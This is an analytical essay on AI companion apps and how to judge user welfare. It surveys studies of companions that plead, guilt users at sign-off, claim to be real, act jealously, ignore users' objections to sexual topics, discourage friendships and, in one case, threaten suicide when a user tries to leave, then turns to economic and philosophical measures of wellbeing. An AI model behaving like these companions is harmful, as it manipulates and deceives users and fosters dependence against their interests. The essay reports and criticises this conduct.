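Guilt may matter more in longer relationships than it did after 15 minutes with Jessie. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) surveyed 344 Character.AI users from two Reddit forums, one of them for people recovering from heavy use. One respondent said that every attempt to stop felt like abandoning someone. Because the respondents came from these forums, the survey is a poor guide to how many users feel this way.

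Companies might drop these tactics if using them drove customers away. When De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people an exchange from a fictional app, intention to stop using it averaged 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after restraint and 70 after the plea not to leave. It averaged 43 after the hint, although people rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. If people behave as they say they would, competition will discourage restraint and pleading but not the hint, which kept people longest.

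### Sixteen people with AI partners

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, looked at much longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people who had been romantically involved with an AI companion between the ages of about 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Some used companion apps and others used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chen and Hiniker sorted the companions' behaviour into three groups:

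- *Manufactured intimacy.* Companions pushed the relationship forward, took the user's side and claimed to be real. One told a lonely traveller that it had eaten at a restaurant near her on a business trip. She knew it had made this up, but felt less alone.
- *Co-dependency.* Companions expressed needs, promised always to be there and kept asking questions. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion wondered aloud whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.
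- *Violated boundaries.* Companions acted jealously, returned to sexual topics after users objected, and started arguments. One woman found that arguing with her AI boyfriend used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay to make up with him.

In the most extreme case, a companion threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to end the relationship. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another companion.

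Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour *Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interests and not their own. These patterns rely on users' kindness, whereas a hidden "cancel" button relies on users giving up. The interviews give decent evidence that the patterns work against users, but the definition also requires that they serve the product, and only the paid-for reconciliation comes close to showing that.

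Chen and Hiniker (2026) report on the same 16 people in a companion paper, *The Arc of Artificial Romance*. Most thought the relationship had been good for them overall, and many valued the constant validation. One said she couldn't tell whether her companion gave her the right answer or the one she wanted to hear. Another said that after being validated so often, she found it harder to comfort other people.

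Some also described AI replacing human relationships. One woman said she had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Another stopped calling her friends so she could text her companion every night, though she later credited its pep talks with helping her make many friends at college. Seven of the 16 had broken up with a companion, and five of them went back. Some returned because they were lonely, without the companion having to plead.

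Sixteen people's accounts are enough to show that these things happen on many different products, and their chats are stronger evidence than memory alone. But Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. The study can't show how common the behaviour is or whether it caused anyone to withdraw from other people. It also can't establish that companies designed companions to be clingy, because a model could have learned jealous dialogue from the novels and forums in its training data.

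Larger collections of chats suggest that such behaviour goes with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. However, a user's absorption in the chat could cause both the romance and the length.

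### Relationships with no natural end

Human relationships often fade when somebody moves, marries or loses interest. An AI companion stays available, so the user has to end the relationship. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, argue that this can leave people feeling responsible for something they no longer want to use. They quote a Replika user who stopped chatting for a day after realising that the companion's existence depended on their visits, and wanted to know how it would manage without them. Knox and colleagues suggest that this sense of duty could lead people to spend time and money and lose some control over their lives.

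A companion can make leaving even harder by acting anxious or appearing to need protection. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it had objected to being switched off. Those people were strangers to the robot, so a companion that someone has talked to for two years could probably make it quite hard for them to delete the app.

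As Knox and colleagues accept, a relationship with no end isn't obviously worse than one that ends, since breakups and bereavements are among the most painful things people go through. Their argument depends on comparing today's companions with better-designed ones, which might act less dependent on the user over time or end their story. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, died if their owners neglected them, which upset many children. Others grew up, found a partner and left. Sam's ship could likewise reach its home port, and Sam could then choose whether to start another voyage. Knox and colleagues describe the causal links they propose as speculative, and there has been little opportunity to test this one. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), no major platform has deliberately designed how a companion relationship ends.

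### Whether companies profit from loneliness

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, think the trouble lies in the business itself. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People turn to companions for relief from loneliness.
2. Companies earn more when users stay engaged and attached.
3. Users who stop being lonely have less reason to stay.
4. So companies can profit by prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve.

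They call this the *engagement-wellbeing paradox*. They call the resulting attachment, which promises closeness while getting in the way of it, "cruel companionship."

There is some support for the third step. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants started using a companion app after a breakup and deleted it about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends and no longer needed the distraction. But the conclusion concerns an incentive, and many trades have a similar one. Dentists, for example, earn more when people have bad teeth. They mostly stay honest because they have professional standards and because patients notice when a tooth still hurts. Users of companions may find it harder to notice that a problem remains, because each chat makes them feel better for a while.

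The size of the incentive also depends on how a company makes money. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could increase this amount fivefold.

The paper is theoretical, and it acknowledges that companies' and users' interests partly overlap and that not every user is affected. It also assumes that AI can't meet people's real emotional needs. Someone like Sam, who mainly wants a good story, might be an exception.

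### Attraction, persuasion and manipulation

A company can try to keep Sam without doing anything wrong. Suppose Sam is about to leave at eleven:

- *Attraction* makes the evening itself better. The story is so good that Sam decides to stay for another chapter.
- *Persuasion* gives Sam a true and relevant reason to stay, which Sam can weigh. The app mentions that the scene has about five minutes left.
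- *Manipulation* gets Sam to stay through pressure, a false belief or a weakness, without improving the evening or offering a good reason. The navigator says it will sit alone in the dark until Sam returns.

Manipulation often depends on people not noticing it, like the covert influence Colburn describes, but it can also work when it's obvious. People still wrote back after Jessie's blatant grab at the arm.

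Cliffhangers are harder to classify. Readers enjoy them in novels, but a novelist doesn't time them to the moment a reader tries to stop. De Freitas and colleagues include timing in their definition of manipulation, which covers emotional appeals that try to override a user's intention to leave after the user has signalled it. Timing alone can't be enough to make a message manipulative, since a friend who says "before you go, your landlord rang" is being helpful. It also matters whether there was anything to tell. If a companion says it has one more thing to share and then has to invent it, the announcement was only a way to delay the user.

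Manipulation is also different from exploitation, which requires someone to gain by making the user worse off. Losing eighty seconds did Sam very little harm. If the same trick took half an hour of Sam's sleep every night and kept the subscription going, it would be both manipulation and exploitation. A feed could exploit Sam without manipulation if Sam found it attractive and couldn't stop using it.

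### When begging is part of the story

A defender of these apps could reply that the pleading is fiction that users asked for. If Sam writes a scene in which the navigator leaves the ship for good, the cook ought to beg. Many people enjoy this sort of drama. Bhat found that searching Character.AI for "boyfriend" brought up characters such as "Aggressive, possessive boyfriend", with tens of millions of conversations each. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, angry with her companion, told it she was going to bed and was more upset when it just said goodnight.

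This reply may explain some of the results in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they chose from popular characters, some of which may have been written to be clingy. It is a weaker explanation for Replika, where they set up a new profile each time and still found manipulation in 31% of replies.

It matters whether the user knowingly chose the behaviour. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that another user had based on a possessive man in a book. His creator may have considered the threat faithful to the book, but the woman who dated him hadn't read it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots, counts guilt-inducing language and cliffhangers as engagement hooks unless the user explicitly asked for a chatty friend or companion. That exception seems too broad, because a user can ask for a companion without asking for one that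 makes it hard to leave.

It also matters whether the companion is asking a character to stay, as in "don't leave the ship", or asking Sam, as in "don't log off". Sam can test this by stepping out of the story and writing "I have to stop now, I'm working tomorrow". If the cook's pleading was only fiction, it should end there. When the woman with the possessive companion told it to stop sexualising an ordinary dinner scene, it apologised and then started again.

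Some pleas to stay come from the app itself, outside any story the user has written. A participant sent Bhat a screenshot of the warning Character.AI showed people deleting their accounts, which said they would lose "the love that we shared". Notifications can also carry a character's jealousy beyond the story. One woman's companion messaged her phone while she was visiting her boyfriend to ask why she wasn't with it instead.

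Fiction can harm people even when they chose it. Knox and colleagues point out that users may pick controlling characters and still, on reflection, want to avoid the effects. One of Bhat's respondents had a character who said he would be lonely and wait forever if the respondent left. The respondent knew he wasn't real but said they couldn't leave him.

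## Ways to measure whether people are better off

A companion app exploits Sam only if Sam ends up worse off, so we need a standard for how well a life is going to tell whether it does. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorts theories of this into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for a person is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them.

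Researchers can't observe any of these directly, so they use *welfare measures*, quantities they take to show how well a person's life is going. Sam's companion can score well on any of the six measures in the table while it is failing Sam.

| Measure | What it counts | How researchers collect it | How the companion could score well and fail Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Hours in the app | Usage records | Sam stays up until three and regrets it |
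| Money value | The payment Sam would need to give it up | Real or hypothetical offers | Going without has become unpleasant |
| Mood during use | How Sam feels at the time | Short questions, often sent to a phone | The evenings are pleasant but the days get worse |
| Life satisfaction | Sam's verdict on life as a whole | Survey questions, often on a scale from 0 to 10 | Sam has stopped expecting much |
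| Satisfied desire | How far Sam gets what Sam wants | Asking what people want and checking whether they got it | The app creates wants that are easy to satisfy |
| Objective goods | Things like friendship and knowledge | Time with friends, people to turn to, knowledge tests | Sam sees friends as often but no longer enjoys it |

Mood and life satisfaction can differ a lot. The parent of a newborn may be tired and irritable most of the day and still rate their life very highly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the rating also depends on what people happen to be thinking about. Sam would probably give a higher rating if the app asked about life in general just after the ship had come through a storm than if a researcher asked during a night shift.

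### What people would charge to stop

For free products, economists usually ask how much they would have to pay someone to give the product up for a while. Unlike surveys about feelings, valuations in money combine everything a person cares about into one number and, if the offer is real, give people a reason to answer honestly.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) report asking about 1,900 American users of AI chatbots in March 2026 whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a single amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The offers were hypothetical. By fitting a curve to the share who refused each amount, they estimated that users would need $124.50 on average, but that half would accept about $11 or less. Of those offered $500, 12% refused.

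The people who used AI most often also valued it most. That could be because it helps them most, or because they would find it hardest to stop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave out any harm from digital addiction.

Asking people for a selling price can also inflate how much they seem to value something. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back, while students who could choose between the same mug and money valued it at $3.12. It is unclear which price is wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend the selling price as the right measure for something people already have, but a company that wanted to look generous would also choose it because it is higher.

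### Four weeks without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known case of these measures disagreeing. The researchers asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. Among those who would accept less than $102, the researchers paid a random group to deactivate and compared them with the rest.

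Those who left spent less time online. They watched more television alone, but also saw more of their family and friends. Although people had asked for about $100 to leave, their wellbeing rose slightly on average, by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety.

When the researchers in the same experiment asked about mood in daily text messages, however, the benefit of leaving Facebook was too small to be clear. Those who left also knew less about the news, though they were less politically polarised. Leaving gave people more time with friends but less knowledge, and a list of objective goods that includes both doesn't show how much of one makes up for the other.

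The gap between the price people put on Facebook and how they felt without it has several possible explanations. People may have wrongly expected to be miserable without Facebook. After the experiment, those who had left asked for less money to leave again, which Allcott and colleagues take to mean that the usual money measures may overstate the benefit. But the lower price could also mean that a habit had faded, in which case both prices may have been accurate when people gave them. Or people may value Facebook for things other than its effect on their mood, such as news of a cousin's wedding. The wellbeing result may also be biased, because everyone knew whether they had left and some may have reported the improvement they thought they ought to feel.

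### Products that people wish nobody had

Another explanation is that leaving alone differs from everybody leaving. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. Like other researchers, they asked students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked the same question but had students assume that the other participants at their university were being paid to leave too. Finally, they asked whether students would want all the participants, including themselves, to leave, and how much they would pay or need to be paid for that. They told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

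| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if the others are leaving | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. In their notation, *u*(1, *X*) is the value of using a product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) is the value of going without it. A world in which nobody uses it counts as zero. For a free product, there are then two ways to measure what a user gains:

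Individual surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

Product market surplus = *u*(1, *X*)

Economists usually report individual surplus, which equals product market surplus if people without the product don't mind that others have it. If they do mind, *u*(0, *X*) is negative and individual surplus overstates product market surplus. The TikTok figures imply that *u*(0, *X*) is −24 − 55, or about −$79. Compared with a world without TikTok, a student who was the only one to leave would be about $79 worse off, while a student who stayed would be $24 worse off.

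When the researchers asked users who wanted a platform gone why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out. They also repeated the study with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or the sight of people on their phones. Students valued maps less when everyone would lose them, but the value stayed clearly positive. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), adds that the average payment for a campus without TikTok rose to $43 when it included students who didn't use the app.

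The exact amounts are somewhat uncertain because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may dislike the platforms more than other students do. On average, participants put the chance of the mass Instagram deactivation happening at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubts that it would happen probably don't explain the result.

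### Whether AI companions are a trap of this kind

People mostly use AI companions alone. Nobody would leave Sam out of a conversation for not having a navigator, and Sam's colleagues may not even know that the ship exists. Fear of missing out therefore seems a weak reason to use a companion, and in this respect companions might be more like maps than TikTok.

But a trap only requires that other people's use makes it worse to go without, which can happen without any fear of missing out. Suppose an ordinary evening with friends is worth 0 to a man in a world without AI companions. Then most of his friends start spending their evenings with AI. An evening without a companion is now worth −6 to him because nobody is free, while an evening with one is worth −2. He would need a payment of 4 to give up his companion, so his individual surplus is positive, but he would be better off by 2 if companions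 didn't exist.

*Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) proves that something similar can happen in a model where people choose between an AI and an online forum. The forum becomes more useful as more people use it, so each person who switches to the AI makes the forum slightly worse for those who stay. The company trains its AI to maximise revenue, and users can end up worse off than if they had only had the forum. A choir that meets on Sam's free evening also depends on how many people take part.

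This could be a trap for people who already live in the city, though it would not be one for Sam, who arrived knowing nobody and had no evenings with friends to lose. Trials in which individuals give up AI can't detect the effect, because everyone else keeps using it. Researchers could test for it by asking the three questions Bursztyn and colleagues asked, ideally somewhere users know each other, such as a university.

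### Deciding which choices to count

Some economists would rather improve how choices are used to measure welfare than replace them with surveys of feelings. The best-known proposal is Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008). They define welfare by people's choices, without trying to work out what a person really wants, and look for choices that stay the same across different conditions.

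In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, a *generalised choice situation* consists of a set of options and an *ancillary condition*. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation, such as when the person chooses or which option is the default, that may affect the choice but that a planner would consider irrelevant to how good the options are. Option *x* is *unambiguously chosen* over *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. They prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

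Suppose Sam makes these choices:

| Condition | Role-play or video feed? | Sleep or another video? |
|---|---|---|
| At noon, planning the evening | Role-play | Sleep |
| At eleven, with autoplay off | Role-play | Sleep |
| At one, with the next video already playing | Role-play | Another video |

By this criterion, the role-play is better for Sam than the feed because Sam picks it every time. The criterion can't rank sleep, because Sam's choices about it conflict. A planner can then disregard choices made under suspect conditions, which Infante and colleagues describe as those that impair a person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a plan. If the planner disregards the choice at one in the morning for this reason, sleep is judged better. Bernheim and Rangel's earlier theory of cue-triggered use would justify disregarding choices made in the hot mode.

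It isn't always obvious whether something belongs to the option or to the conditions of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether it would still apply if somebody else made the choice. If a friend picked a red car for Sam, the car would still be red, so its colour belongs to the option. They also treat hunger as part of the situation in which a person consumes something, not as a distortion. Loneliness probably works the same way, so if Sam picks the companion only on lonely evenings, those choices aren't mistakes, because loneliness changes the situation Sam is choosing for. Choices Sam makes just after a notification arrives are much easier to discard.

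The criterion has two weaknesses when a product can change people. After a year of being drawn in, Sam might pick the companion in every condition, which would make the choices unambiguous even though the product had shaped them. Sam also never gets to choose whether other people have companions, so Sam's choices can't reveal a collective trap.

### Whether there is a true preference underneath

Infante and colleagues doubt that removing mistakes leaves a consistent preference behind. They call the general approach *preference purification*, which means working out what people would choose if they reasoned without error. They argue that it pictures each person as an *inner rational agent* inside a faulty psychological shell. The steps are roughly these:

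1. A choice is a mistake only if there is something the person would have chosen with full attention, information and self-control.
2. That gives economists a standard only if the error-free person would choose consistently, whatever the irrelevant conditions.
3. Good reasoning doesn't guarantee such consistency.
4. So when people's choices depend on irrelevant conditions, there may be no true preference to recover.

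The third step is the important one, and they defend it with a story about a cafeteria, where Joe takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is an imaginary person with Joe's tastes but perfect knowledge, memory, reasoning and willpower. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't work out from these facts how much health is worth a slice of cake. If reasoning doesn't settle the question, he can follow his inclination and take whatever is at the front without breaking any rule.

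They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Customers who pay more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing would rather pay less. Staying up with the feed until three is probably closer to the electricity case than to the cake, if Sam objects to it at every other hour of the day. Choosing between an hour with the ship's crew and an hour with a novel is more like the cake. Sam may pick whichever is nearer to hand, and looking harder would not reveal which one Sam really prefers.

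The objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel than against economists who claim to know what people would choose with perfect willpower, because Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives no ranking when the remaining choices conflict. It is more of a problem for their step of removing impaired choices, because a planner needs a standard of good choosing to call Sam's choice at one in the morning impaired, and the choices themselves don't provide one.

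*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, arguing that it needs only *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this view, an economist can point out that Sam's wish to be rested conflicts with Sam's habits without claiming that there is a perfect reasoner inside Sam's head. That seems right, but people can often resolve such a conflict in more than one way. Sam, for example, could go to bed earlier or stop minding being tired.

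### Creating a craving and satisfying it

Even if economists solved these problems and could measure perfectly how far people get what they want, an example from Parfit suggests this wouldn't be enough. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, so this will never happen. The injections give no pleasure, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

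Parfit expects almost everyone to refuse an offer that would give them a very strong desire every day and fulfil each one, and he thinks they would be right. Yet the offer is excellent if a life goes better the more desires it fulfils, weighted by their strength. A daily survey that asked people whether they had got what they wanted would also record a perfect score.

Heathwood (2020) explains that Parfit favours *global* theories over *summative* ones. A summative theory adds up all of a person's desires, while a global theory counts only desires about a large part of one's life or the whole of it. On a global theory, the injections don't improve your life, however many desires they satisfy, because you would prefer a life without the addiction. Some defenders of summative theories reply that only certain desires should count, such as those for things the person finds attractive. The drug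 gives no pleasure, so the craving for it looks more like wanting without liking.

Global desires can change too. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill that replaces everything a man cares about. He would otherwise have gone on loving his family, friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and would have had a happy and satisfying life. After taking the pill, he scores at least as well on every general measure of subjective wellbeing. Many people would still think he had lost something, and he would have agreed if asked beforehand.

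In a 1998 paper on population ethics, the philosopher Christoph Fehige drew a more general conclusion from cases like the drug. According to his *antifrustrationism*, creating a desire and satisfying it does no good, because what matters is that people don't have frustrated desires. In his example, somebody paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish for that. Kate now has one more satisfied preference, but according to Fehige this has done her no good.

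Ordinary desire-counting adds a point for each satisfied desire and subtracts one for each frustrated desire, while antifrustrationism only subtracts for the frustrated ones. Suppose an app gives a contented person a nightly craving for it and satisfies the craving on 29 nights out of 30. The month scores +28 under ordinary desire-counting and −1 under antifrustrationism. Now suppose the person already longed for company every night and would have had none without the app, which satisfies the longing on 20 nights. Under antifrustrationism, that month scores −10 with the app and −30 without it. By this measure, an app can improve a person's score only by satisfying desires they would have had without it.

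That distinction is useful for products like Sam's, but most people find some of the theory's implications hard to accept. If satisfied desires count for nothing, a long and happy life with one small disappointment is worse than never having existed. Fehige accepts this. The theory also seems to deny that a child gains anything by coming to love Bach. Fehige could reply that the child already wanted to enjoy life and that Bach satisfies this wish, while Parfit's drug doesn't satisfy it for anyone. Finally, a system could improve someone's score by removing their desires, just as Elster's fox no longer has a frustrated desire for grapes once it has decided they are sour.

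### The experience machine

The drug does nothing for the person's mood, so a hedonist can easily explain what is wrong with it. The philosopher Robert Nozick tested hedonism itself with another thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines that neuropsychologists have built a machine that can give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years, you would come out briefly to choose your next experiences. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

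He thought people would have good reasons to refuse. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't brave or kind or witty. They also want contact with a reality that people haven't made. If he is right, pleasant experience isn't all that matters to people, and someone could get a perfect score for mood while missing a great deal in life.

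People's refusal to enter the machine is good evidence against hedonism only if they refuse for reasons like these. They might instead refuse because they prefer the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call *status quo bias*. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, then asked whether they would like to leave. When he said nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. That rose to 50% when he told them they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and to 87% when he told them they were really a prisoner in a maximum-security prison.

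If people cared about reality above everything, most would leave the machine in all three versions, so status quo bias probably explains part of the usual refusal to plug in. But these results don't support hedonism. In the version that gave no details, about half were ready to give up everyone they knew for a reality with no promise that it would be pleasant, even though status quo bias favoured staying.

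Later experiments tried to remove the bias altogether. Dan Weijers asked people to choose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent about half his life in the machine without knowing it, and their answers split fairly evenly. Weijers also found that some people refuse the original offer for reasons they were told to ignore, such as the risk of the machine breaking down. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter a machine, perhaps because someone who takes a pill stays in the real world. Together, the experiments suggest that many people give some weight to reality, but less than the first reaction to Nozick's story implies.

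Unlike someone in Nozick's machine, Sam knows that there is no ship and is really doing something, since the plot depends on what Sam writes. Nozick's objections apply more to what the crew seem to feel. If Sam enjoys the navigator as a character, little is missing. But if Sam's happiness depends on believing that the navigator cares, and the navigator doesn't, then Sam lacks part of what Sam values, even though a mood survey would give the same score in both cases.

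A measure of objective goods could detect this by counting friendship only when there is somebody to return it. But somebody has to decide which goods belong on the list, and defend it to people who prefer the navigator to another acquaintance. Nussbaum's focus on opportunities reduces this problem, because a researcher would only have to find out whether Sam could see a friend, not whether Sam did.

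## Tests for telling an endorsed want from an induced one

Most accounts of wellbeing give some weight to what Sam wants. But Parfit's drug example shows that not all wants can count equally, since a supplier can create a craving and then satisfy it. So anyone judging Sam's companion needs a way to tell which wants Sam would endorse.

A want can be both endorsed and induced, like the pupil's love of Bach. The useful question is therefore whether Sam endorses a want that the companion may have induced. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have suggested at least six ways to find out, and three versions of Sam help to compare them:

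- *Weekly Sam* joins the ship's crew on Sunday evenings, enjoys it, and skips it without much thought when something else comes up.
- *Regretful Sam* plays every night until two and regrets it every morning.
- *Isolated Sam* also plays every night, but defends it. Several times in the past year, Sam began to make a friend and the companion discouraged it. Sam now thinks it was right about all of them.

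### Whether Sam wants to have the want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having *second-order desires*, desires to have or not to have some other desire. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular want to be the one that moves a person to act. Course notes from Pomona College explain the difference with Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug.

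Frankfurt describes three addicts. The unwilling addict does not want to act on the craving. The "wanton" addict has never considered whether to want the drug. The willing addict is delighted with the craving and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it faded. All three take the drug, so records of their use might look the same.

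The reflection test is to ask Sam, at a calm moment, "Do you want this want to move you?" Regretful Sam says no, like the unwilling addict. Weekly Sam and isolated Sam say yes. Many people are probably wantons about their video feeds, meaning they have no view on whether they want to be moved by the desire to watch until somebody asks them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two common objections. The first is that "identifying" with a desire could mean merely admitting that one has it, which is too weak, or approving of it, which is too strong, because people don't fully approve of many traits that are their own. The second is that if a desire needs approval from a higher-order judgement, that judgement seems to need approval too, which starts a regress. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give Frankfurt's reply that when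 people identify decisively with a desire, their commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. This may end the regress, but it doesn't show where a person's decisiveness came from, even when the person is as decisive as Isolated Sam.

A person's considered judgement can also be worse than the desire it condemns. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty because he believes helping him is wrong.

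### Why causes aren't enough

Ashton and Franklin apply a similar idea to recommenders. They call a preference about a preference a *meta-preference*, and argue that nobody can identify manipulation without knowing people's meta-preferences. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Recommenders change what people like, and people welcome some of the changes.
2. A welcome change and an unwelcome one can have the same kind of cause.
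3. So looking only at what caused a change can't separate them.
4. To separate them, one has to know whether the person wanted to change in that way.

People sometimes want their preferences to change, which counts against several technical proposals, including the penalty on unnatural preference shifts. If someone dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, a feed of recipes that changed their taste would do them a favour, yet the penalty might prevent it. If similar recipes made a committed vegetarian crave bacon, the vegetarian could reasonably object.

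Ashton and Franklin add that people have preferences about *how* their preferences change. Sam might be glad to become interested in astronomy because of a good story, but not because of a hundred well-timed notifications. They suggest that a recommender could warn people before showing them something likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings do for content.

The second step seems right. A smoker who hires a hypnotist welcomes a method that would be outrageous if a stranger used it on them. But meta-preferences are not enough to rule out manipulation, because isolated Sam is happy to want the companion. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences and so make its other influence look legitimate. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how easily a recommender could change them. A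 fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. The influence of a year of nightly conversation probably falls between the two.

### Whether Sam would accept how it arose

The philosopher John Christman thinks that a want's history matters as well as the person's present attitude to it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman set for a desire to be autonomous. In plainer words, they are:

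- The person didn't resist the process that produced the desire, or wouldn't have resisted it if they had paid attention to it.
- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
- The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

People usually have to guess how their wants developed, but a companion app may have a complete record. An investigator could show regretful Sam every notification that came before a late night, or isolated Sam every remark the companion made about a colleague, and then ask whether Sam minds. Colburn's test for covert influence is similar, but it depends on whether the explanation for the want would still hold once Sam knew it, not on whether Sam would object.

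In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman admits two remaining problems. First, what people would have said if they had reflected can depend on irrelevant accidents. Second, people can value a want but hate how it arose, as when someone loves playing the piano but hates the methods of the "crotchety old teacher" who taught them. Regretful Sam could likewise be furious about the notifications and still love the story.

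In a 2009 book, Christman asks instead whether people would feel *alienated* from a trait after reflecting on its history, meaning they couldn't accept it as part of their life story. People who put up with their faults can pass this test. But Quante argues in *Autonomous by default* (2012) that the condition is too weak because it seems to exclude only deep alienation. Regretful Sam might call the late nights a bad habit, feel no deep alienation from them, and pass the test.

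Isolated Sam is a harder case. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman notes that conditioning can be so severe that people still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. His second condition should exclude such cases, but to apply it here we would have to know whether the companion had inhibited Sam's self-reflection, which is much of what we wanted to find out. Checking that Sam's wants fit together wouldn't help either, because, as Christman points out, somebody can manipulate a whole life "coherently".

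### What a well-informed Sam would advise

People may also want something only because they don't know enough. On *full-information* accounts, as Norlin (1995) explains them, what is good for a person is roughly what they would want for themselves if they fully understood their situation and the ways their life could go, both intellectually and in imagination. This better-informed self is often called an ideal adviser. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, what counts is what the adviser would want the actual person to want, which can differ from what the adviser would want in their own position. For example, a Sam who knew everything might have no use for a companion but still recommend one to a lonely Sam.

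Two examples show the appeal of the idea. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes Dave, an unhappy loner who would love to have a cat but has never thought of getting one. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot made by aliens. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. Someone who stays up late because they believe a chatbot suffers when they log off might be in Alfred's position.

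The philosopher Connie Rosati criticised these accounts in 1995, partly because no single person may be able to hold all the information. To know from the inside what ten years with the ship's crew would be like, the adviser would need the habits and concerns that those years produce, which differ from those needed to know what ten years with a close group of friends would be like.

Another problem is that Sam might have no reason to listen to the adviser. According to Norlin, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and someone who had absorbed all those lives might care about very different things. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu describes Rosati's related point that the accounts identify people with their current motives, although people can have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that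 a person's ideals are among their motives. This reply helps with regretful Sam, who still has the ideal of a rested life, but less with isolated Sam, who may no longer have any ideal of friendship for the adviser to draw on.

In practice, a tester can correct one false belief at a time and see whether the person still wants the same thing. For example, Sam is isolated and believes that a breakfast invitation from colleagues was only polite. If the colleagues say they meant it and Sam believes them, Sam may want to go.

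### Limits, comparisons and better options

The three remaining tests rely less on what Sam says.

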